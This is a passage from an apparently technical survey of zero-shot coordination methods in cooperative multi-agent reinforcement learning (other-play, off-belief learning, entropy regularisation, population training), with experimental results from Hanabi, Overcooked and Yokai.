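| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
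| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play barely lowered the self-play score. The auxiliary task raised the cross-play score more than other-play did, although it has nothing to do with symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they can establish about their cards. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised the average by another 4.4 points, but by only 1.4 when the worst agent is left out of each group, so much of the extra gain came from avoiding one very poor partner in twelve.

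The agents with the simplest neural networks cooperated almost perfectly after other-play. With more complicated networks, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell. The best other-play agent tended to use colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, or followed them with a number hint to make the meaning clear. Its worst partner took any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is arbitrary, but other-play can't remove it because it stays the same however the colours are reordered.

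These results are from 2020, and later methods have scored higher. Forkel and colleagues reached 24.45 without other-play, which leaves little room for improvement because some deals make a perfect 25 impossible.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an agent trained with both other-play and the auxiliary task, and one with the published self-play agent that had averaged 20.99 in cross-play. The players knew nothing about either agent, and the researchers alternated which agent came first. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that lucky deals wouldn't favour either agent.

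People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 percent of their games with the other-play agent and in 85 percent with the self-play agent. In those games they kept the points they had already scored, unlike under Bard and colleagues' scoring. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3. If the two agents were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.004.

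That is good evidence that people did better with this particular agent, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of other-play, because the agents came from different training set-ups. It does show that cross-play between AI agents can be a poor guide to play with people. The self-play agent scored only 3 points lower with agents from other seeds than with its own partner, but a further 12 points lower with humans.

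### Two levers and two rounds

The proof that other-play is optimal assumes that only one mixture of policies attains the highest score. Treutlein and colleagues found a very small game in which this assumption is false. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers, and they earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't. Each player sees the other's first choice before the second round.

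The players have no way to coordinate in the first round, so they pull at random, with an expected payoff of 0. If they fail to match, they are no better off in the second round, because one would have to switch levers while the other stayed put, and nothing in the rules distinguishes the players. (Treutlein and colleagues extended other-play to cover this kind of symmetry, in which the players swap places.) If they do match, they can match again by both repeating their first choice or both switching to the other lever.

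Both policies average 0.5, because the players match in the first round half the time, and when they do, they are certain to gain a point. No policy has a higher other-play score. But when a player who repeats meets a player who switches, they fail every time they matched in the first round, and average −0.5. Relabelling the levers doesn't help, because swapping left and right doesn't change what "repeat" means. Like "first takes the slot" and "second takes the slot", each policy works only if both agents follow it.

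The difficulty disappears with three levers, a version described in *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025). Players who match in the first round should repeat their choice, because switching would leave them guessing between two untouched levers. Players who don't match should both move to the one lever that neither has pulled. Either way, only one option stands out, so the players always match in the second round. Whether other-play works can therefore depend on small details of a game.

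Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs of policies with other-play on the two-lever game. Of these pairs, 51 percent were of one kind and 49 percent were of the other. Policies from separate runs scored an average of −0.03 in cross-play.

They suggest that something similar may explain why other-play left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. If so, better optimisation wouldn't close the gap, because each run may already have found one of the optimal policies under the other-play objective. The agent that took every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card" fits this explanation, though Hu and colleagues didn't check whether its policy was one of them.

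### Label-free coordination and tie-breaking

To find out what would be optimal, Treutlein and colleagues turned the condition about labels into a formal game, the label-free coordination game, whose players are the developers. Each developer receives a copy of the same underlying game, with all the states, actions and observations randomly renamed, and applies a learning rule to it. This produces a policy for every role, but the developer keeps only the one for its own agent. The kept policies are then translated back into the original labels and play together, and all the developers receive the resulting reward. The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning rule that earns the most reward when every developer uses it.

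Other-play alone doesn't solve this problem, because it may give one developer "repeat" and another "switch". A tie-breaking function solves it by ranking the policies that are equally good under other-play. The ranking can't depend on labels and must always produce a single winner. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free problem. They also prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every developer to use it, so no developer gains by abandoning it alone.

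A tie-breaking function could favour something sensible, such as policies in which the players' actions are more closely related, but Treutlein and colleagues used an arbitrary one in their experiments. It was an untrained neural network with random weights that turned the record of a game into a number. A developer trains several policies, averages the network's output over many games played with each, and keeps the policy with the highest average.

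The records must not contain any labels, so the software renames the actions in order of appearance. The first action becomes 0, the next new one becomes 1, and so on. "Left, left" and "right, right" both become 0, 0, while "left, right" and "right, left" both become 0, 1. The network can therefore distinguish repeating from switching without any information about which lever is which.

This works only if each developer has at least one policy of the preferred kind, and a developer who trains two policies will have one about three times in four. The average cross-play score was 0.14 with two policies to choose from and 0.50, the highest possible, with eight or more.

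The choice of policy depends on the network's random weights. Treutlein and colleagues considered "repeat" the more reasonable policy, but only 4 of the 20 sets of weights they tried led to it. With the other 16, every developer's agents would have abandoned a lever that had just worked.

### What developers may share

Tie-breaking only works if all the developers use the same function, which in the experiments meant the same network with the same random weights. But agreeing on random weights is as arbitrary as agreeing to pull lever 3, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude such agreements. Treutlein and colleagues therefore took their own proof as evidence that the problem was badly posed. If its optimal solution depends on an arbitrary shared choice, progress on the problem as stated doesn't advance the original goal.

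Better tie-breaking can't always fix this, because sometimes all the policies that other-play favours are unreasonable choices for strangers. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate this with a three-round game with three levers. In the first two rounds, the players earn 1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 otherwise. In the third round, they earn 1 if the first player pulls lever 3, whatever the second player does.

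The extra task makes the players distinguishable, so a policy can have one of them move after a failed first round while the other stays. The best policies by the other-play measure all do this, and they earn 2 in total. But "the first player moves" and "the second player moves" are equally good, and strangers have no basis for choosing between them. They would be wiser to pick at random between levers 1 and 2 after a failure and to repeat their choice after a success. That policy earns only 1.5, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem selects it.

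Treutlein and colleagues mention some less arbitrary ways to break ties. All developers might share a natural bias towards simple policies, which would favour "repeat". Developers could also choose the policy that training finds most often. In the three-round game, 44 percent of runs produced the same kind of policy, and 21 percent produced the next most common kind. Choosing the most common policy would be useless in the two-round game, where the split was 51 to 49.

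Another possibility is to change what counts as a symmetry. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection allows a separate relabelling at each decision point. Treutlein and colleagues use a game with ten levers and two rounds to show that this rules out too much coordination. Two players who happened to match in the first round couldn't agree to repeat their choice, because nothing would link the second-round levers to the first-round ones, and they would have to guess again. Other-play relabels the whole game at once, so it lets them repeat. With only two levers, the same link between rounds also lets them settle on switching. Treutlein and colleagues ask whether an intermediate notion of symmetry would allow as much coordination as possible without creating ties.

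Treutlein and colleagues also restate the problem. Each developer writes its own version of a learning algorithm and trains an agent on a randomly chosen game. Beforehand, developers may share high-level ideas for the algorithm, but not labels, random seeds, parameters, code or other implementation details. They could presumably share the idea "repeat what has just worked", but not a particular set of random weights. Treutlein and colleagues admit that the boundary between high-level ideas and implementation details is vague, and they offer no formal definition.

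The new statement is closer to what separate companies could realistically do. Wolski and colleagues' pairing of 11 versions of other-play in Yokai only partly tests it. They say that ideally several independent teams would each build the algorithm from its description, but that this would cost too much.

Companies might not even share the high-level idea. Wolski and colleagues contrast their test with earlier work by Keane Lucas and Ross Allen, who paired agents trained by different zero-shot algorithms. Coordination between such agents is a harder problem, and neither statement of zero-shot coordination covers it.

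### Games that offer nothing to choose by

Other-play prevents agents from relying on shared labels but gives them nothing to use instead. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) built a card game to isolate this problem. Two agents must privately pick the same card out of five. Before choosing, they have seven steps to point at cards, but in the basic game neither sees where the other points.

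Self-play agents learned to match their own partners every time but matched strangers no more often than chance. Other-play agents did no better than chance even with their own partners, because relabelling had made all five cards interchangeable and the players exchanged no information.

People in this situation would look at a card and follow each other's gaze. Benintendi and colleagues imitated this by giving each agent a map of the parts of the scene that its partner's neural network was weighting most heavily. They kept other-play and added a training objective that rewarded an agent for attending to the card its partner was about to attend to. With these changes, the agents matched 87 percent of the time with their own partners and 82 percent with agents from other runs.

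The comparison with plain other-play is uneven because the new agents had a channel of information that the others lacked. But the channel alone wasn't enough. Without the objective that tied attention to the cards, the agents fell back to chance. Without other-play, they matched perfectly with their own partners but only at chance with agents they hadn't trained with, presumably because they could again rely on a fixed card. For agents from different developers, the method would also require each company to expose part of its agent's internal processing in a format the others could read, which is a much larger commitment than agreeing on a learning rule.

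### Finding the symmetries

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries before training. This list is easy to write for Hanabi because its colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues assumed that the developer already has such a list, but in a large game with hidden information, finding all the symmetries automatically can be computationally infeasible.

If the list of symmetries is incomplete, other-play leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. Benintendi and colleagues found this problem in OvercookedV2, in a kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe and the other must infer it. Earlier researchers had applied other-play by swapping the two ingredients, and their agents averaged 47 points in cross-play. Those agents saw a fixed map of the kitchen and had also formed conventions tied to particular positions in the room, which swapping ingredients did not prevent. When Benintendi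 and colleagues replaced the map with a view centred on each agent, the average rose to 117. Plain self-play scored 104 with the new view, so other-play itself added 13 points, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in these averages.

Muglich and colleagues try to learn useful relabellings from play instead. They describe a trade-off in choosing the set. Other-play with no relabellings is just self-play, but if the set included every possible rearrangement of policies, an agent would in effect be training to adapt to a random partner. The ideal set would cover all the policies a sensible stranger might use and leave out the bad ones.

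They propose using "expected return symmetries", which are relabellings that turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one, where "optimal" allows for a fixed amount of random exploration. These relabellings don't have to preserve the rules of the game. Suppose two players earn a point immediately if both choose action 0, and earn the same point one step later if both choose action 1. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't a symmetry of the game. But it turns one optimal policy into the other, and two developers could easily train agents that learn different ones.

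To find these relabellings in Hanabi, each agent trains several policies by ordinary self-play. It then swaps a pair of actions and trains a neural network to relabel the observations so that those policies still score well. After trying 64 swaps, it keeps the 11 relabellings that best preserve the score and uses them for other-play. Each agent did this separately, so the agents didn't depend on a shared list of relabellings.

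The average cross-play score was 4.02 with plain self-play, 8.61 with other-play over all 120 colour symmetries, and 21.64 with the 11 learned relabellings. Self-play scores were close to 24 in all three cases. The learned relabellings can swap actions that reordering colours cannot, so they can discourage conventions that ordinary other-play does not. The other-play score of 8.61 is well below the 15.32 that Hu and colleagues obtained with the same colour symmetries and a different base method, so the benefit of other-play depends heavily on the base training method.

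The results in OvercookedV2 were much less impressive. Learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents coordinated poorly even in self-play.

The method also depends on which self-play policies an agent starts from. It only searches for relabellings of actions and observations, so it fails in the game with two levers and two rounds, where no such relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch".

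## Training methods that lead separate runs to the same strategy

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries and can still leave some arbitrary conventions in place. Off-belief learning and entropy regularisation, which don't need such a list, each change self-play so that, at least in theory, separate training runs all reach the same strategy.

### Grounded policies and the cat-and-dog game

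When a Hanabi player is told "this card is green", the rules guarantee that the card is green. If the team only ever names the colour of playable cards, the player can also infer from that habit that the card is playable. An agent with a grounded policy ignores such habits and infers from a partner's action only what the rules guarantee. It can still give hints on purpose, because it expects its partner to use the hints' literal content.

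A small signalling game shows the benefits and drawbacks of grounding. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to name the animal. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the reward. She can instead remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal himself, which lowers the reward by 3, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns 10 for a correct answer, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gets 1 if he declines to guess. They share all rewards. The payoffs are from *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of their 2025 paper.

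| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog | Bob gives the light no meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses "on" for cat** | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| **Alice uses "on" for dog** | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| **Alice removes the barrier** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Alice ends the game** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes that every Bob names the animal correctly when he can see it. In the last column, Bob doesn't guess, because guessing at even odds would average 0.

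If Alice believes with probability p that Bob shares her code, signalling with the light has an expected reward of 10p − 10(1 − p). This exceeds the net reward of 7 for removing the barrier only when p is above 0.85, so she should remove the barrier when playing with a stranger who is equally likely to have learned either code. A pair that trains together has no reason to remove it, since signalling earns them 3 points more.

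### How off-belief learning works

In self-play, what the light tells Bob depends on Alice's habits, and Alice's best habit depends on how Bob responds to the light. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, break this circle by fixing in advance what each agent assumes about its partner's past actions. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a base policy π₀, usually one that picks every action at random.
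2. At each decision, work out how likely each possible hidden situation would be if everyone had followed π₀ up to now.
3. For each available action, calculate the expected reward if everyone follows the new policy, π₁, from now on.
4. Give the actions with higher expected rewards a higher probability under π₁.

The exact rule for the last step is

π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(a | τ)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | τ)/T)

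where τ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, Q(a | τ) is the expected reward from step 3, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. T is a positive number called the temperature. When T is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action.

If Bob sees the light come on, he learns nothing and declines to guess, because a random Alice would have turned it on just as often for a cat as for a dog. If the barrier comes down, he sees the animal and names it, whatever he assumes about Alice. Alice therefore expects 1 from either signal, 1 from ending the game, and 7 from removing the barrier, so she removes it.

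The method depends on treating the past and the future differently. If Alice simply trained with a random partner, she would expect Bob to act at random even after seeing the animal. His average score would be a third of a point, less than the 3 points deducted for removing the barrier, so she would end the game. Hu and colleagues compared the approaches over ten runs each, in an earlier version of the game that deducts 5 points for removing the barrier. Self-play agents scored 10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the others. Agents trained to respond to a random partner ended the game, and agents trained to respond to those agents immediately adopted arbitrary light codes. Agents trained with the first level of off-belief learning scored 5 in every pairing.

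Its result is unique because one can calculate it backwards from the last decision of the game. At that decision, the base policy fixes the agent's beliefs and there is no future play to consider, so every action has a definite value and the formula gives it a definite probability. At the decision before that, the future policy is already settled, so the same reasoning applies, and so on back to the start. Equally good actions get equal probabilities, so ties don't make the result depend on chance.

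This argument requires players to take turns. In the corridor, both robots move at once and neither has a past action to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can end on either side. Developers could treat the moves as two hidden turns, so that the robot moving second would choose as if the other had followed the base policy. If the base policy were random, both sides would be equally good, so both robots would choose at random and collide half the time. If it leaned left, both would keep left, but choosing that base policy would itself require the developers to agree on a convention.

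In turn-based games such as Hanabi, the base policy matters much less. Hu and colleagues prove that any base policy ignoring private information leads to an optimal grounded policy as the temperature approaches zero.

### Building conventions in levels

A grounded policy ignores some useful information, because real partners don't act at random. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, the partner may know something that makes it a bad one. Off-belief learning can recover such inferences by using the finished policy as the base policy for another round of training. A level 2 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, a level 3 agent assumes a level 2 agent took them, and so on. These inferences become conventions, but in principle every training run develops the same ones because it starts from the same policy.

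Hu and colleagues trained five separate runs of each method in two-player Hanabi. For comparison, they trained other-play agents with the same network design and the auxiliary task of predicting which cards are playable. They also trained a program on records of human games to imitate people, and paired each kind of agent with it.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitator of people |
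|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 score of 20.92 shows how far a team can get in Hanabi without conventions. The agents seem to have been grounded. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60 percent of the cards they played. In roughly another 28 percent of plays they knew only the number, but those cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Agents at later levels played fewer cards with full knowledge and inferred more from their partner's behaviour.

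Conventions account for only about 3 of the 24 points that the best pairs score. The cross-play gap stayed below 0.4 points at every level, compared with 2.4 for other-play. Scores with the imitator are much lower, but still about twice what the other-play agents scored.

### Keeping the beliefs accurate

In a game as large as Hanabi, agents can't calculate the probabilities in step 2 exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a separate neural network, the belief model, on games played by the base policy to predict a player's own hand. During training, the agent samples a hand from this model, simulates its own action with that hand and its partner's reply, and learns from the simulated rewards.

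*Off-Team Learning*, by Cui, Hu and colleagues, identifies a weakness in this procedure. The belief model learns from one policy's games, but the agent uses it in games played by the next policy. The difference is extreme at level 1, where the random base policy scores close to zero and the new policy reaches about 20 points. The model soon has to predict hands in long, successful games unlike any in its training data, and some of its predictions contradict what the players already know.

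Their remedy uses the new policy to choose the situations the belief model is trained on, while the model still interprets actions as if the base policy had taken them. They tested it in a harder, two-life version of Hanabi and let impossible guesses corrupt the training. The improved belief model produced a valid guess more than 99.5 percent of the time, up from about 83 percent for the ordinary one. The average cross-play score at level 1 rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

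Cui and colleagues also trained each policy with partners from neighbouring levels, so that it met more varied situations. In standard Hanabi, the cross-play score of ordinary off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. With the wider training for both the policy and the belief model, the score kept rising and reached 24.30.

Separate runs of off-belief learning agree with each other, but this doesn't guarantee success with agents trained by another method, which may have settled on a different strategy. Hu and colleagues paired their agents with Rank Bot, an other-play agent that relies on number hints, and with Color Bot, a similar agent that they had rewarded early in training for hinting colours. Their level 4 agents scored 21.78 with Color Bot but only 14.46 with Rank Bot. Other-play agents scored 22.81 with Rank Bot, which came from one of the other-play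 runs, but only 4.05 with Color Bot. When Cui and colleagues added 3,200 recorded games by Rank Bot to an agent's training, its score with Rank Bot rose only from 14.47 to 15.66.

### Entropy regularisation

Entropy measures how random a policy's choices are. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomness to the training signal, scaled by the entropy coefficient α. Most developers use a small bonus to make their agents explore. Forkel and colleagues found that a much larger bonus can keep agents from forming arbitrary conventions.

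Their three-action game shows why. Two players get 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, and lose 2 if one chooses each. Action 3 guarantees 1. With the bonus, training in this game settles where, for any two actions a and b,

α × ln(π(a)/π(b)) = expected payoff of a − expected payoff of b

With a larger α, the same difference in payoffs therefore produces a weaker preference. Solving these equations for two values of α, with both players using the same policy, gives the following results.

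| Entropy coefficient | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| 1.2 | 28% | 28% | 44% |

At 1.0, a slight preference for action 1 still raises that action's payoff enough to sustain the preference. Another run could just as easily end up favouring action 2 to the same degree. At 1.2, the bonus gradually removes any such preference, and all runs end with the same probabilities.

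The agents at 1.2 are too random to play well and average only about 0.69. After training, the developer can switch them to greedy play, where each agent always takes its most likely action. Both then choose action 3 and score 1. This works because the agents had already learned which action was best, and the bonus was only stopping them from choosing it consistently. Greedy play doesn't bring back arbitrary conventions here, because the agents had no preference between actions 1 and 2 for it to exaggerate. At 1.0, it would turn the 48 percent chance of choosing action 1 into a certainty.

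Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of this general kind has a finite threshold for α above which training leads to the same policy from any starting point. That policy is also symmetry-equivariant. Relabelling a solution under one of the game's symmetries also produces a solution, so when there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged. Developers therefore don't need to know what the symmetries are.

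The theorem has changed since the paper first appeared in November 2025, and the researchers have issued an erratum. A version from February 2026 covered learning in separate steps, even from noisy estimates. The latest version proves the result only for an idealised learner that adjusts its policy continuously and exactly. Both versions assume that the policy stores a separate set of probabilities for each possible history, whereas a neural network has to generalise from one history to another. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect the effect in practice but does not guarantee it.

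The bonus must reward randomness only in the current choice, not the chance to act randomly later. Suppose that players who match on action 1 or action 2 go on to an extra round with ten meaningless actions. If agents were also rewarded for future randomness, they would have a new reason to settle on one of those two actions to reach that round, so raising α would make the problem worse.

### Hanabi results with a higher coefficient

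Forkel and colleagues tested the idea in Hanabi with independent PPO, a standard self-play algorithm, without relabelling or a belief model. In two-player games with a coefficient of 0.01, agents averaged 24.51 with their own partners and 15.45 in cross-play. With a coefficient of 0.05, they averaged 24.48 with their own partners and 24.45 in cross-play. Off-team learning had reached 24.30 in cross-play.

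Cross-play scores also collapsed with the low coefficient in games with three, four and five players. At higher coefficients (0.05 for three and four players, 0.08 for five), agents with one of the network designs averaged 24.55, 24.30 and 23.59 in cross-play, all within 0.3 points of their self-play scores.

The size of the two-player improvement is uncertain because each average comes from only four runs, so a single odd agent takes part in half of the mixed pairings. A second batch trained at 0.01 scored 22.78 in cross-play, compared with 15.45 for the first. That still leaves a gap of 1.4 points, while there is almost none at 0.05.

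Another setting, λ, can bring back the gap. Independent PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how many more points the team will score, and λ controls how much training relies on those predictions. If the critic happens to overrate hints about one colour, the agent may learn to prefer them, which breaks the symmetry. The scores below are for an entropy coefficient of 0.05.

| λ (lower means more reliance on the critic) | Self-play | Cross-play |
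|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

At λ = 0.5, raising the entropy coefficient to 0.10 brought the cross-play score back up to 22.13. At λ = 1, there was no gap, but the agents played badly with everyone.

All these agents learned by self-play, so self-play does not inevitably produce a large cross-play gap. But self-play scores are almost useless for detecting one. In the original two-player comparison, the agents that failed with unfamiliar partners scored slightly higher with their own, so a developer who chose settings by self-play score alone would have picked the ones that produced those agents.

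Developers wouldn't have to agree on an exact coefficient. Forkel and colleagues paired agents trained with different coefficients and found them almost perfectly compatible once both values were high enough. Network design mattered more. Agents whose networks had no memory of earlier turns did much worse with partners they hadn't trained with, possibly because they had to put more meaning into each hint.

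In Overcooked, the cross-play scores also approached the self-play scores as the coefficient rose, and greedy play recovered some of the score lost to randomness. The reason is harder to identify there, because a more random partner also exposes an agent to more situations, and Gessler and colleagues had found that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures in that game.

### When randomness gets in the way

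The cat-and-dog game shows how a high coefficient can rule out the best grounded policy. When the penalty for removing the barrier was 3, coefficients from 8.1 to 8.5 led Alice to remove it and Bob to name the animal he saw. These values are much larger than in Hanabi because they have to offset rewards of 10. Forkel and colleagues then raised the penalty to 8. Removing the barrier is still the best option for strangers, since it earns 2 and ending the game earns only 1. But a coefficient high enough to prevent light codes also made Bob name the wrong animal too often, even when he could see it. Alice learned to end the game instead, and greedy play didn't fix this because she had never come to prefer removing the barrier. Other-play and off-belief learning both find the better policy in this version.

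High entropy can also leave agents guessing when a safe choice is available. Suppose two agents score 3 if they both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, 2 if they both choose action 3, and nothing if they mismatch. With enough entropy, they give the first two actions equal probability and the third a lower one. Under greedy play, they then pick at random between the first two and average 1.5, when they could score 2 by both choosing action 3. The training stops agents from favouring one of two equivalent actions, but it doesn't teach them to look for the action that stands out.

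Yokai posed a more serious problem for every method. Players try to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. Hints can show several colours and needn't be true. A player can also end the game early, which earns far more if the cards are grouped and loses the game if they aren't. For *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (2026), Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues trained 12 runs of each method on a small version with nine cards. To separate coordination from memory, they let agents keep seeing the colours of cards they had already looked at.

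| Training method | Two players: self-play | Two players: cross-play | Three players: self-play | Three players: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| High-entropy self-play | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | not tested | not tested |

In the two-player game, high entropy more than doubled the cross-play score but left a cross-play gap of 3.4 points. The agents still misjudged what unfamiliar partners' actions implied. When they ended a game early, they won 99 percent of the time with their own partners and 69 percent with agents from other runs. With three players, the gap closed only because the agents had learned to end the game at once, which wins about 3 or 4 percent of the time. A small cross-play gap therefore indicates success only if the scores are also good.

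The methods also rank differently in two-player Yokai than in Hanabi. High entropy does best in Hanabi, followed by off-belief learning and then other-play, while in two-player Yokai other-play does best and off-belief learning does worst. Combining other-play with higher entropy can help. Its two-player cross-play score rose from 1.1 to 4.8 when the entropy coefficient increased from 0.01 to 0.05, but at 0.08 the agents stopped learning anything useful.

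Off-belief learning has less information to start from in Yokai, because hints that may be false reveal little by themselves. Further levels raised its self-play score but didn't consistently improve cross-play, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues don't settle why. As a rough comparison, five people averaged 5.7 over 25 games without the memory aid.

### Agreement beyond one version of the code

The close agreement in Hanabi is between runs of similar code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* tested 11 different versions, but only of other-play.

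Forkel and colleagues wrote their own version of off-belief learning and reached a cross-play score of 24.30 in two-player Hanabi. This is some evidence that another team can reproduce the method without the original code. But two versions can score equally well and still give hints different meanings. Pairing agents from the two versions would test more directly whether the meanings match.

Developers would also have to agree on details such as how many levels to train. An agent trained to level 4 may expect its partner to infer that a hinted card is playable, while a level 1 agent would wait for more information. Treutlein and colleagues would let developers share high-level ideas. "Start from random play and train four levels" and "use a high entropy coefficient and then play greedily" are both short enough to count, and neither specifies what any particular hint should mean.

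The guarantees for both methods apply to games in which all players receive the same reward, but agents competing for a free slot have different rewards. Hu and colleagues leave extending off-belief learning to games in which players' rewards differ for future work.

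## Training with a population of varied partners

Off-belief learning and high-entropy training lead separate runs to the same strategy, which helps an agent only if its partner was trained with a similar method. A developer who can't rely on having such a partner can instead train an agent to work with partners that play in many different ways.

The usual recipe has two stages. The developer first builds a pool of partners, then freezes their policies and trains one new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. For a pool of n partners with policies π₁ to πₙ, the second stage looks for the policy π that maximises

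(1/n) Σᵢ J(π, πᵢ)

which is the new agent's average score across the pool. A policy that achieves this is a best response to the pool. The partners have stopped learning, so only the new agent can adjust. If a pool for the corridor contains some robots that keep left and some that keep right, a new robot that can see its partner start to move will learn to choose the matching side.

### Fictitious Co-Play

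Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version of this approach called Fictitious Co-Play and tested it in Overcooked. They trained 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a copy saved at half its final score, and the finished agent. The first two stand in for less skilled partners and take no extra training.

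The researchers tested what each part of the method contributed by leaving out the earlier versions and by varying the partners' network designs. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with partners from outside the training pool.

| Training pool | With an imitator of people | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and earlier versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
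| Seeds only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seeds and varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The earlier versions made by far the biggest difference. This fits the later finding by Gessler and colleagues that unfamiliar situations cause most failures in Overcooked, because a clumsy partner leaves the kitchen in states that two fully trained agents would never reach. The gain may therefore have less to do with unfamiliar conventions than the method's design suggests. Adding seeds helped up to a point. With the imitator, the score rose from 8.4 with 4 seeds to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

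Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every method in the study. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with a self-play agent, an agent trained with an imitator of people, or an agent from a group of 32 that had all trained together. Participants also said they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although its lead over the agent trained with an imitator was barely significant (p = 0.047).

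The agents' movements suggest why. In kitchens with two pots, the other agents strongly favoured one of them, much like the self-play agents that waited at the wrong pot in Carroll and colleagues' study. The Fictitious Co-Play agent split its work between the pots 55.5 to 44.5, close to people's split of about 57 to 43. The agent also moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens, probably because it got stuck behind people less often.

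Freezing the partners matters because agents that learn together tend to adopt the same habits. A group of 32 such agents can end up with little more variety than one self-play pair.

### What the pool leaves out

This method has a weakness in the lever game. The best response to a pool of self-play agents is to pull whichever full-reward lever is most common in that pool, and the most common lever will usually be different in another developer's pool. Neither developer's agent has trained with a partner that pulls the odd lever, and adding more seeds won't produce one.

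The players also get only one move, so the agent can't learn anything about its partner before choosing. Population training can help more in longer games, where an agent can watch its partner and recognise a way of playing it met in training.

Hu and colleagues list population training among the methods that failed to produce agents able to coordinate with strangers in Hanabi. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, since the same methods would fail in the lever game. The scores in their appendix are less discouraging, with agents from two populations of four averaging about 23.4 within their own population and about 20 with the other. But the two populations gave colour hints different meanings, and the scores between them stayed that high only because the agents rarely used those hints. Hu and colleagues also judged the agents hard for people to play with.

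The agents in each population learned together instead of training against a frozen pool, so this wasn't a test of Fictitious Co-Play. The two populations' settings were also more similar than those of the 12 agents in the study's main experiment, so the score of 20 isn't directly comparable with the main results.

### Making the partners differ

Changing the seed doesn't guarantee much variety. In the Overcooked experiments of *PopGen* (2026), the partners in Fictitious Co-Play's pool mostly fetched onions, and the agent trained with them scored zero with its worst new partner. Several methods therefore add a term to the training signal to reward differences between partners.

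Trajectory diversity trains a set of self-play policies to produce trajectories that are as different as possible, then trains a best response to all of them. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in a game. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) reports that the method achieved better cross-play than other-play and off-belief learning in a modified version of Hanabi. The method's inventors had changed the rules because the full game would have taken too much computation.

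Maximum-entropy population training averages the partners' action probabilities and rewards the pool when this average has high entropy. If one robot always keeps left and another always keeps right, each has zero entropy, but their average is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy. The reward can therefore favour a pool of consistent partners with opposite habits, whereas ordinary entropy regularisation makes each agent more random. But two robots that each choose a side at random have the same average, so this measure alone can't distinguish partners with clashing conventions from partners with none.

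Lucas and Allen's own method, Any-Play, produces the variety with a single pair of agents. At the start of each game, one agent privately receives a random number z between 1 and N. A separate network tries to identify z from what the other agent observes, and both agents receive the reward

R = R_game + λ log q(z | o)

where q(z | o) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct number and λ is a positive weight. The first agent learns to play in a recognisably different style for each number, and the second learns to work with all the styles. Only the second agent goes on to meet strangers.

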